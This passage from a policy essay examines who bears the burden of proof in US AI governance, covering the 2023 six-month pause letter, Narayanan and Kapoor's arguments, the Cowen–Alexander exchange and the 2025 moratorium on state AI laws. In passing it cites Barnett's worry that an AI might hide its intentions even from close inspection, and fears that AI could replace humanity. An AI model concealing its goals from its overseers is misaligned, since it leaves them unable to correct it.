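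Federal policy was already moving his way. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on safe AI. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In July the White House released an AI Action Plan with more than 90 policy actions (Wilson Sonsini, *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan called for cutting regulation and speeding up the use of AI (Lima-Strong, *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’*, a sympathetic account, describes most of the plan as a consolidation of orders Trump had already issued.

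The word "barriers" implies a continuation baseline, in which AI advances unless a rule hinders it. On the current-law baseline, Biden's order was the status quo until Trump revoked it on 20 January, so a strict follower of Whately would have asked Trump to show what was wrong with it. But Biden had asked developers for reports and test results without making them wait for approval, so developers could release AI without permission under both presidents.

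### A liberal argument for the same burden

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also put the burden on those who want restrictions, but they rely much less on the internet's economic record. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, one that may change society as much as electricity did but is not a separate species that could take over. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue from what makes government power legitimate, holding that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

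They object to using estimates of the probability of human extinction to justify limits on AI. A forecaster can base such an estimate on past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. A forecaster can also use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroid size rises, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

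Track records can't settle whom to believe either, because someone could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anybody noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

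Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, because a reasonable person can reject them. They also call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". People who want to limit freedom must answer the objection that their estimates are too high, while Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low.

This argument does not depend on which state of affairs came first. If the United States had licensed AI developers since 2010, an appeal to the 1997 tradition would fail, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask the government to justify the licences. They rely on Whately's presumption against restrictions, which can hold even where his presumption against change favours keeping the restriction.

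In May 2026 they extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable abilities could justify keeping some products off the market. They write that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that a more extraordinary intervention needs a stronger justification.

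They also doubt that such controls would work for long. Governments can limit nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, and even then limiting them has taken treaties, inspectors and occasionally military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models, then restrict downloads, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of controls where they would stop.

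They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is software that finds security flaws in other software far faster than a person can. Attackers could have used these tools, but the tools were free to everyone, and defenders made them standard practice. For biological weapons, resilience would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that resilience needs a government good at ordinary policymaking, which they do not think the United States has.

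By November they accepted, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By the status quo they mean existing professions, organisations and rules. A person could agree with them about self-driving cars and still want to hold AI capability at its current level while hospitals and courts adapt.

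### Uncertainty, risk to others and repair

If nobody can estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can estimate how restrictions would change it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk. There are no past halts in AI development to learn from, and reasonable people reject their claim too. Thierer's appeal to unseen benefits has a similar problem, because a benefit or harm that nobody can foresee might be enormous or might not exist.

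Narayanan and Kapoor can give up the claim about restrictions and keep their conclusion. On their view, a developer who only wants the state to leave her alone does not have to give it a forecast, and the state must still justify restricting her. They also recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. This reply seems sound, but it makes the argument rest almost entirely on the developer's liberty.

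The same uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate well, so if they wait until the risks are unmistakable, they will probably act too late. They suggest reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and government expertise in testing models, all of which they expect to cost companies little. Kapoor and Narayanan also list transparency and auditing among the measures that people with opposing views of AI agree on. So uncertainty supports gathering information more clearly than it supports a ban or leaving AI alone.

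Presumptions of liberty usually cover people who endanger mainly themselves. They allow someone to climb without a rope but not to store dynamite in a block of flats, and the neighbours can object to the dynamite without first agreeing on how likely it is to explode. If a new AI system could kill people who never agreed to the risk, its developer looks more like the person storing dynamite. Those people could also turn the principle of legitimacy against the developer, by asking why they should stake their lives on the belief that the system is safe when that belief is controversial too.

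Defenders of the presumption can answer that nearly everything people do puts someone at risk, so risk alone can't cancel it. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) recommends asking whether a model adds danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines, and regulating particular applications instead of models. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) observes that electricity, aviation, medicines and teenage drivers are risky too. However, American law requires pilots, drug makers and teenage drivers to get permission first.

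Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions on AI companies punish toolmakers for what criminals do with the tools. This argument is persuasive about misuse, where a criminal's decision comes between the company and the victim. It is much weaker when the danger is that a system will act against everyone's wishes, including its users'. The developer would then be most directly responsible, so restricting it would not burden an innocent bystander.

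Developers' freedom also has some legal protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the US Constitution significantly constrains proposals to license AI models or classify AI research, and that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

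Remedies after harm work only if someone can repair the damage or pay for it. Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage. Its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so a selfish company would ignore most of the danger even if it fully understood it. No remedy would be possible after human extinction, because no one would be left to bring a case or pay damages.

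Section 230 further weakens the case for using the internet as a model. Online companies needed no approval beforehand and had less liability afterwards, and Thierer credits both for their success. But if approval is unnecessary because people can sue afterwards, protecting companies from lawsuits removes part of that justification. Carson told the Senate that people now widely criticise Section 230 for enabling unchecked harms, and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI.

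Thierer can reply that his rule already makes an exception for irreversible catastrophe. If advanced AI falls under that exception, the objection doesn't refute the rule. But he requires a "compelling case" before the exception applies, so critics of AI would still bear the burden of proof, and they would have to meet it before the first disaster gave them evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience makes more kinds of harm survivable. Controls that rely on a single chokepoint could leave society unprepared when the chokepoint fails.

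Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes a middle course between requiring approval and relying on lawsuits. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he would have it do the same for the most severe AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask where the probabilities came from. Insurers could still usefully estimate what a given disaster would cost, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

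### Applying the 1997 reasons to frontier AI

The 1997 Framework warned officials in its fourth principle not to assume that sixty years of rules for older media would fit the internet. The same caution applies to governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with a thirty-year-old policy for websites.

Some of the original reasons apply well to AI. AI changes faster than the web did, so detailed rules would go out of date even sooner. This is an argument against fixed technical requirements in a statute, but not against the kind Winter and Bullock want, which regulators could update quickly.

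The argument from cheap entry and wide competition applies to people who build products on top of AI models. In his 2025 testimony, Thierer asked Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different regulatory definitions. She has a real grievance if she is making a tutoring app. But she isn't training a frontier model, which takes vast computing power that only a few companies can afford. A licence required only for those companies' largest models could leave her unaffected.

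The broad consensus test is also easier to meet than defenders of the default tend to assume. The White House asked for agreement on the goal of a regulation, and almost everybody shares the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe. They disagree about how likely one is and whether a given rule is necessary to prevent it. The necessity requirement therefore still protects developers, but that protection depends on an argument about AI that the Framework never had to make.

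The 1997 rule suits most AI products for the reasons its drafters gave, since the seller of a bad tutoring app can refund its customers, as a bad online bookshop can. Those reasons only partly justify applying the rule to frontier models, and where they don't, it still applies because Congress has not replaced it. People who want to keep frontier models under the rule can still argue from liberty or from the drawbacks of controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but the success of the web is weak evidence that a mistake with a frontier model could be corrected afterwards.

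## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

In early 2023 an American company could train an AI model of any size without permission. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked for an exception to this for the most powerful models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time, eight days earlier. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute had consulted Bengio and Russell on the text.

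### What the institute wanted stopped

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but did not name anyone to verify it. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Companies would refocus their research on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. They would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and establish liability for harm caused by AI.

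Nine days later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that during the pause companies could go on selling the systems they had already released, and most AI research could continue. The institute suggested using a limit on the total computation used in training to decide which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. It also conceded that the new rules and institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

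### GPT-4 as the level to hold

The letter treated the capability of the strongest model as the status quo. It asked that this stay at its March 2023 level, so that training a more powerful model was the change that needed justifying. Almost everything else could change. A company with a weaker model could train one as good as GPT-4, and anyone could build new products on GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), noted that OpenAI had given GPT-4 plug-ins, which connect it to other software, less than two weeks after its release. Mowshowitz welcomed the letter but expected the pause to slow progress very little, because laboratories could keep gathering data and improving their methods. He valued the pause as practice in cooperating.

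The letter's forecast used a continuation baseline. It described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race", so it asked every important developer to pause at the same time. One company could not keep AI as it was in March 2023 by pausing, since its rivals would continue. The institute believed that the companies wanted a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one alone.

### Who had to prove what

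According to the letter, laboratories should not build powerful AI until "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks. This puts the burden of proof on the decision to develop such systems, and the letter requires more confidence for systems with larger potential effects. It does not specify who "we" refers to.

The letter said the safety protocols should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a criminal trial, that standard protects the person accused of doing harm, but here the developer would have to meet it before acting. A footnote cites as precedent the principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That test is much easier to meet, since a car that occasionally kills its driver can pass it without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

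The drafters also accepted a burden of proof. They wrote that "extensive research" had shown profound risks, and cited twelve works in support. They cited two technical reports for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. To show that societies can stop a technology, they gave four examples, including human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might "at some point" be important before training future systems.

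The letter made a reasonable attempt to show that some AI could do grave harm, but its case for stopping at GPT-4 in particular was thin. It quoted OpenAI and then declared "That point is now", with no argument for choosing GPT-4 over its successor. In the FAQ, the institute allowed that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best humans at almost any task, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the first work on the letter's reference list, rejected the letter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) quotes her as saying that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" Her concerns included the concentration of power in human hands and damage to the information people rely on.

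The letter also left it unclear when the pause would end. It asked for "at least" six months, but it separately set a condition with no date, that "we are confident". If the pause expired after six months, anyone who wanted to extend it would have to make the case for doing so. If it lasted until the condition was met, anyone who wanted to resume training would have to make the case.

Aaronson (2023), a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, asked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. Read literally, the letter's condition probably would have, since nobody in 1440 could have been confident about the effects of printing. The drafters did have a reason to treat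 AI differently, since it might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But their condition also covers the propaganda and lost jobs they listed beside that danger.

Mowshowitz, one of the supporters, made a similar complaint. He thought the condition was close to a "de facto ban", because no one could prove beforehand that a technology with wide social effects would do more good than harm. He would have required certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, meaning no threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Under his version, developers would not have to forecast the job market, though certainty about containment may be just as hard to reach.

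If nobody can meet the condition, a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) argued that this would happen by default, since an AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. He pointed to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to close every plant. The institute preferred the example of the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and went back to work. Barnett accepted that example and put the chance of a long, open-ended restriction on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. The biologists could agree on which experiments to forbid and how to do the others safely, but AI researchers in 2023 had no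 comparable rules to adopt. That makes Barnett's worry the more plausible one for a pause that ends only on proof of safety, though a fixed expiry date would have addressed much of it.

### Cowen's argument that stability was ending anyway

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, rejected the idea of keeping the world as it was a few days before the letter became widely known. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) observed that most living Americans had known only a world in which their country was dominant and fairly safe and technology did not change radically. He thought AI was about to bring radical technological change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance and safety. He concluded that there was no "ongoing stasis" to choose, and that the sensible question was what people would gain from an upheaval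 they would go through anyway.

Cowen was right that the world would change. Even under a complete pause, GPT-4 would have kept spreading through schools and offices. But a government can still choose between larger and smaller changes. The argument is also partly circular, because AI would end the calm only if people kept developing and using it, and the pause was meant to suspend some of that development. A war over Taiwan could end the calm without AI, but it would hardly be a reason to add a second upheaval unless AI helped with the first. Cowen did think that AI could prolong American dominance and help against other existential risks, though that claim needs its own evidence.

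Cowen expected to be asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Mowshowitz took up the comparison in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He agreed that stasis could not last and had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But if everyone had to board some plane eventually, he wrote, he would "probably get to work on airplane safety". He thus accepted Cowen's forecast but denied that it settles when to board. His reply is good if waiting makes the plane safer.

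### Alexander's reply about uncertainty

Cowen also argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would bring, and that extinction is only a "distant possibility" like every other specific future. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" because of this unpredictability, the benefits of AI, and the danger of letting China lead.

The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's argument the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He summarised the fallacy as the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. His main example was an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would worry about it even though we knew nothing about its purpose. He then tried three ways of making Cowen's argument work.

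On the first view, inventions have almost never threatened to kill everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander answered that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, which would put the risk near 100%. His comparison is weak, since *Homo habilis* did not build *Homo erectus* the way people build AI, but it is enough to show that the estimate depends on which past cases are counted.

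The second reading treats extinction as one of, say, a hundred possible outcomes and gives it a 1% chance. Alexander objected that people can divide the future into as many outcomes as they like, and that the outcomes need not be equally likely. This is his best point against Cowen. Extinction could come about in many ways, so it need not be improbable even if each of them is.

On the third reading, a danger counts as zero if nobody can prove it. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, and took this as a reason for calm. The mistake is real, but Cowen did not quite make it, because he called extinction distant but never impossible.

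Alexander then claimed that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His own objection to the second reading defeats this rule. Suppose AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change little. A person who knows nothing about these outcomes can't give each one 50%, because the total would be 150%. Alexander based his own 33% estimate of extinction risk on years of thinking about the question, not on the 50% rule. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a government can't restrict anyone based on such a number.

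Alexander showed that ignorance about AI does not make it safe, but he did not answer Cowen's argument about stasis, which Cowen could still make even if the risk were 33%. By Alexander's reasoning, people who want a pause should not take comfort in ignorance about its effects either.

### A pause as an intervention

Several critics argued that a pause would itself be a large and risky act. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because "we don't enforce pauses on most new technologies." This is Whately's presumption applied to the continuation baseline. Belrose also predicted that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models during a pause, that some development would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and that computer chips would keep improving, so companies could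 make a sudden leap once the pause ended.

The leap would be more serious after a longer pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after a decade but only about 15% greater after six months. Better algorithms would add to this. Barnett cites an estimate for image-recognition systems in which the computation needed for a given result halves every nine months, and combining the two rates gives a factor of about 1.8 after six months. A company's first step after the pause could therefore be somewhat larger than usual, but this is a much stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to the one in the letter.

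Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023) focused on enforcement. It argued that no American agency had clear authority to order a halt, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because data and computing power have countless permitted uses. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, disagreed. In an interview with Albergotti, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he said that only a few companies produce the necessary chips, and that the largest computing sites draw so much power that they are visible from space. Tegmark was probably right about the few laboratories able to go beyond GPT-4 in 2023. Brookings' doubts carry more weight for a long pause, during which the necessary computing would get cheaper.

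Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, predicted that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security and drive away talent, while accomplishing very little. A short pause could do all of that if politicians extended it. But Cowen made these confident predictions just after writing that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of radical technologies. Someone that uncertain about the effects of AI should be nearly as uncertain about the effects of halting its development.

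### What happened afterwards

No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", and that the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, now spoke of "slowing down" AI. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he had mainly wanted to let people voice their fears without being called Luddites, and he considered the letter an overwhelming success by that measure. US senators held hearings and the British government called a summit on AI safety, though the spread of ChatGPT would presumably have prompted some of this without the letter.

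The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) asked for more permanent rules than a pause. It said governments should register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and require a licence to deploy them, which developers would get only by proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". As in the letter, the burden of proof was on developers, but the licence did not depend on holding capability at the level of a particular month. It also applied later, at deployment, whereas the letter had tried to stop companies from training stronger systems at all.

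Tegmark still refused to treat continued development as inevitable, and compared such talk to persuading a country that it is bound to lose a war. He was right that a forecast about what people will do is no reason for them to do it, but Cowen's forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI systems were completing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved famous mathematical conjectures that were far beyond GPT-4. A government that wanted to hold AI at the level of March 2023 would now have to take away tools that people use every day.

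## The 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years

A little over two years after the open letter, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called *preemption*, and it often does so by replacing state rules with a national one. This proposal would have blocked enforcement of the state laws without setting a national rule.

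### What the House passed

The ban took up a few paragraphs of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the proposal, under which no state or local government could enforce for ten years a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. An automated decision system meant any process derived from AI, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. A bank's credit-scoring formula would fit this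 definition even if the bank didn't call it AI.

The moratorium would have suspended existing state laws as well as blocking new ones, and mainly those that restricted AI. States could still have enforced laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or simplify permits, as long as those laws put no special requirements on AI. They could also have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Read literally, the first exemption would have covered an ordinary consumer protection law only if its main purpose was to help AI, though a state could have argued that such a law does not regulate AI in the first place.

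States had enacted nearly 100 AI laws by the summer of 2025 and were considering nearly 1,000 more, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The ban would have stopped Utah from requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. It would also have stopped Colorado from enforcing a 2024 law, not yet in effect, against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. California could not have enforced its law on summaries of training data, which X.AI later failed to block in court, until 2035.

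### Broadband money and a compromise that lasted a day

The Senate was handling the bill under budget rules, which exclude provisions that are not mainly about money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. A state that took part of $500 million in new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted that the moratorium was now labeled a "temporary pause". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by late June the label also included the word "voluntary".

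Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, denied that the condition was voluntary. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she calculated that the $500 million in new money was 1.2% of a $42.45 billion programme, and argued that the wording put the whole programme at risk. Federal officials had already assigned $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, Utah could not do so until it promised not to enforce its AI laws, even if it never asked for new money. Cruz said the condition applied only to the $500 million. The difference mattered because a governor could turn down $10 million, each state's share if the new money was divided equally, but hardly any governor could give up $317 million that the state had already planned to spend.

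Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Their deal would have let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on matters such as deceptive practices, children's safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Reason reports that the Institute for Law and AI warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and might not save the laws Blackburn cared about, while Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the ban, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Courts would probably have had to decide which laws were exempt, case by case.

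Blackburn withdrew from the deal in less than a day, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Still, the opposition was broad. A press release from Cantwell's side, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

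### Which side was proposing the change

Supporters worried most about conflicting rules. Fortune (2025) quoted Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio as saying, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Supporters also argued that the United States was racing China and could not have states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", in the words of talking points from Cruz's committee. They also wanted to give Congress time. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Retail Federation said there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but asked for a pause on enforcing existing state laws as well as future ones.

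These supporters treated the lack of federal AI rules, which goes back to the 1990s, as the status quo and each state law as a departure from it. They also judged the danger by where state legislation was heading. Thierer, who had asked Congress for such a moratorium in May, spoke of a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". By Reason's figures, about nine in ten of these were still proposals, and most state bills never pass. It can be sensible to act on a forecast. They were asking Congress to step in early against a trend in legislation, much as the open letter had asked laboratories to do against a trend in AI.

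Opponents wanted to preserve the states' power to legislate and the protections residents already had. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn told the Senate, according to Andrews. She listed bills on privacy and on digital copies of people that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the ban would end state experiments with AI rules.

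If current law is the baseline, the opponents were right that the ban's supporters were proposing the change. States already had the power to regulate AI and had used it, and removing that power required an act of Congress. Whately's presumption against change would therefore put the burden of proof on Cruz. Whately's presumption against restrictions is harder to apply, because the ban would have lifted restrictions on companies by restricting legislatures. Someone who cares only about the companies' freedom could still ask each state to justify its law. That would justify repealing bad state laws individually, but the ban would have suspended good and bad ones together.

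The patchwork argument is strong for some laws and weak for others. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it could not comply with two states that made incompatible demands about training. But a company can show a notice to customers in Utah and leave it out in Nevada, just as insurers adapt their policies to each state. Even where the argument is strong, it supports a single national rule and not obviously the absence of any rule. TechNet, a trade association, expected Congress to use the pause to write a national rule. But the ban did not require Congress to write one, set no deadline before 2035, and would have removed one of the main reasons companies had for wanting a national law.

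### From the executive order to the bills of late 2026

Trump tried again to block state AI laws with an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and was to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states with such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

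The order gave the familiar reasons, a patchwork of rules and a race with "adversaries". It added that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results. It also credited the administration's policies with "trillions of dollars of investments" in AI. If so, the state laws already in force had evidently not deterred investors, and the case for overriding state laws rested mostly on future ones.

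Trump and Blackburn agreed that there was no national standard but disagreed about what should apply until there was one. Trump's order said that "until such a national standard exists" his administration had to restrain the most onerous state laws. Blackburn had said in July that until Congress passed protections that could replace the states' own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." Trump therefore treated AI with few rules as the interim position, while Blackburn treated the states' rules as that position. She had objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed those protections. In 2026 she introduced her own bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. In its long title she promised to eliminate regulatory differences between states, and its stated purpose included safeguarding children and creators.

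The states kept passing AI laws. California passed the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. New York's governor signed a similar law eight days after Trump's order.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower preemption. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use, and could enforce laws that apply to everyone. The draft roughly separates the laws for which the patchwork argument is good from those for which it is weak.

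According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would override California's training-data law and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft therefore borrows from laws that states could not have enforced if the 2025 ban had passed. Perhaps Congress would have written similar rules without them, but this is some evidence for Paul's view that state experiments are useful.

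The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the reason for the limit was "forcing Congress to remain engaged". The draft's requirement for independent audits of the largest developers would expire at the same time. If Congress did nothing, the federal audits would stop and the states could regulate development again, so those who wanted to keep the states out would have to persuade Congress again within three years.

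Some safety groups thought even three years was too long. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that turned a floor, which states may exceed, into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Ceiling" was an accurate description for rules on development. The draft counted a company's decision on whether a model is safe enough to release as part of development, so a state could not have required stricter tests before release.

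The dispute continued into the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a bill Cruz was negotiating with two other senators would still override state AI laws. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for minimum federal standards that states could add to.

By December the leading public bills did what the groups had asked on this point. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main proposals on frontier AI, one of which is Trahan's, overrides stronger state laws. All three would also let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, so seventeen months after the Senate vote Congress had still not produced the national framework that the ban was supposed to allow time for. If the ban had become law, there would probably have been no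 state or federal rules for frontier AI during those months, though Congress might have bargained differently if states had been unable to regulate.

### The ban compared with the 2023 letter

Supporters of both moratoria pointed to how little people knew about AI. The letter's supporters said nobody understood powerful AI well enough to build more of it, and the ban's supporters said it was too early for fifty legislatures to write rules for it.

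| | Open letter of March 2023 | House ban of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcement of state and local laws that regulate AI, including existing ones |
| What continues | Sale of released systems, most AI research, training of weaker models | AI development and sale, federal law, state laws that ease AI's adoption, criminal penalties |
| Duration | At least six months | Ten years (five in the Cruz-Blackburn compromise) |
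| Exit condition | Unclear: either the date, or confidence that effects will be good and risks manageable | The date alone |
| Who must justify lifting or extending it | Whoever wants an extension, if the date decides; developers, if confidence does | Whoever wants an early end or an extension, since either takes an act of Congress |
| Who enforces it | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse; no named verifier | Courts; in the Senate version, the Commerce Department through broadband grants |

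The ban would have changed more of what already existed than the letter would have, because it would have suspended laws already in force, while the letter would have left GPT-4 on sale. The letter proposed pausing development beyond GPT-4 so that people could write rules, and the ban would have stopped the rules while development continued. An equally strong letter would have called for GPT-4 to be switched off, and a ban as limited as the letter would have let states keep their AI laws and asked them to pass nothing stricter for six months.

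The ban was also twenty times as long. If AI capability doubled every year, as in the earlier invented example, it would grow about 1.4 times in six months and about 1,000 times in ten years. Legislators who waited six months would still be dealing with much the same technology. After ten years, they would have to start writing rules for systems very different from those of 2025, without having tried any state rules in the meantime.

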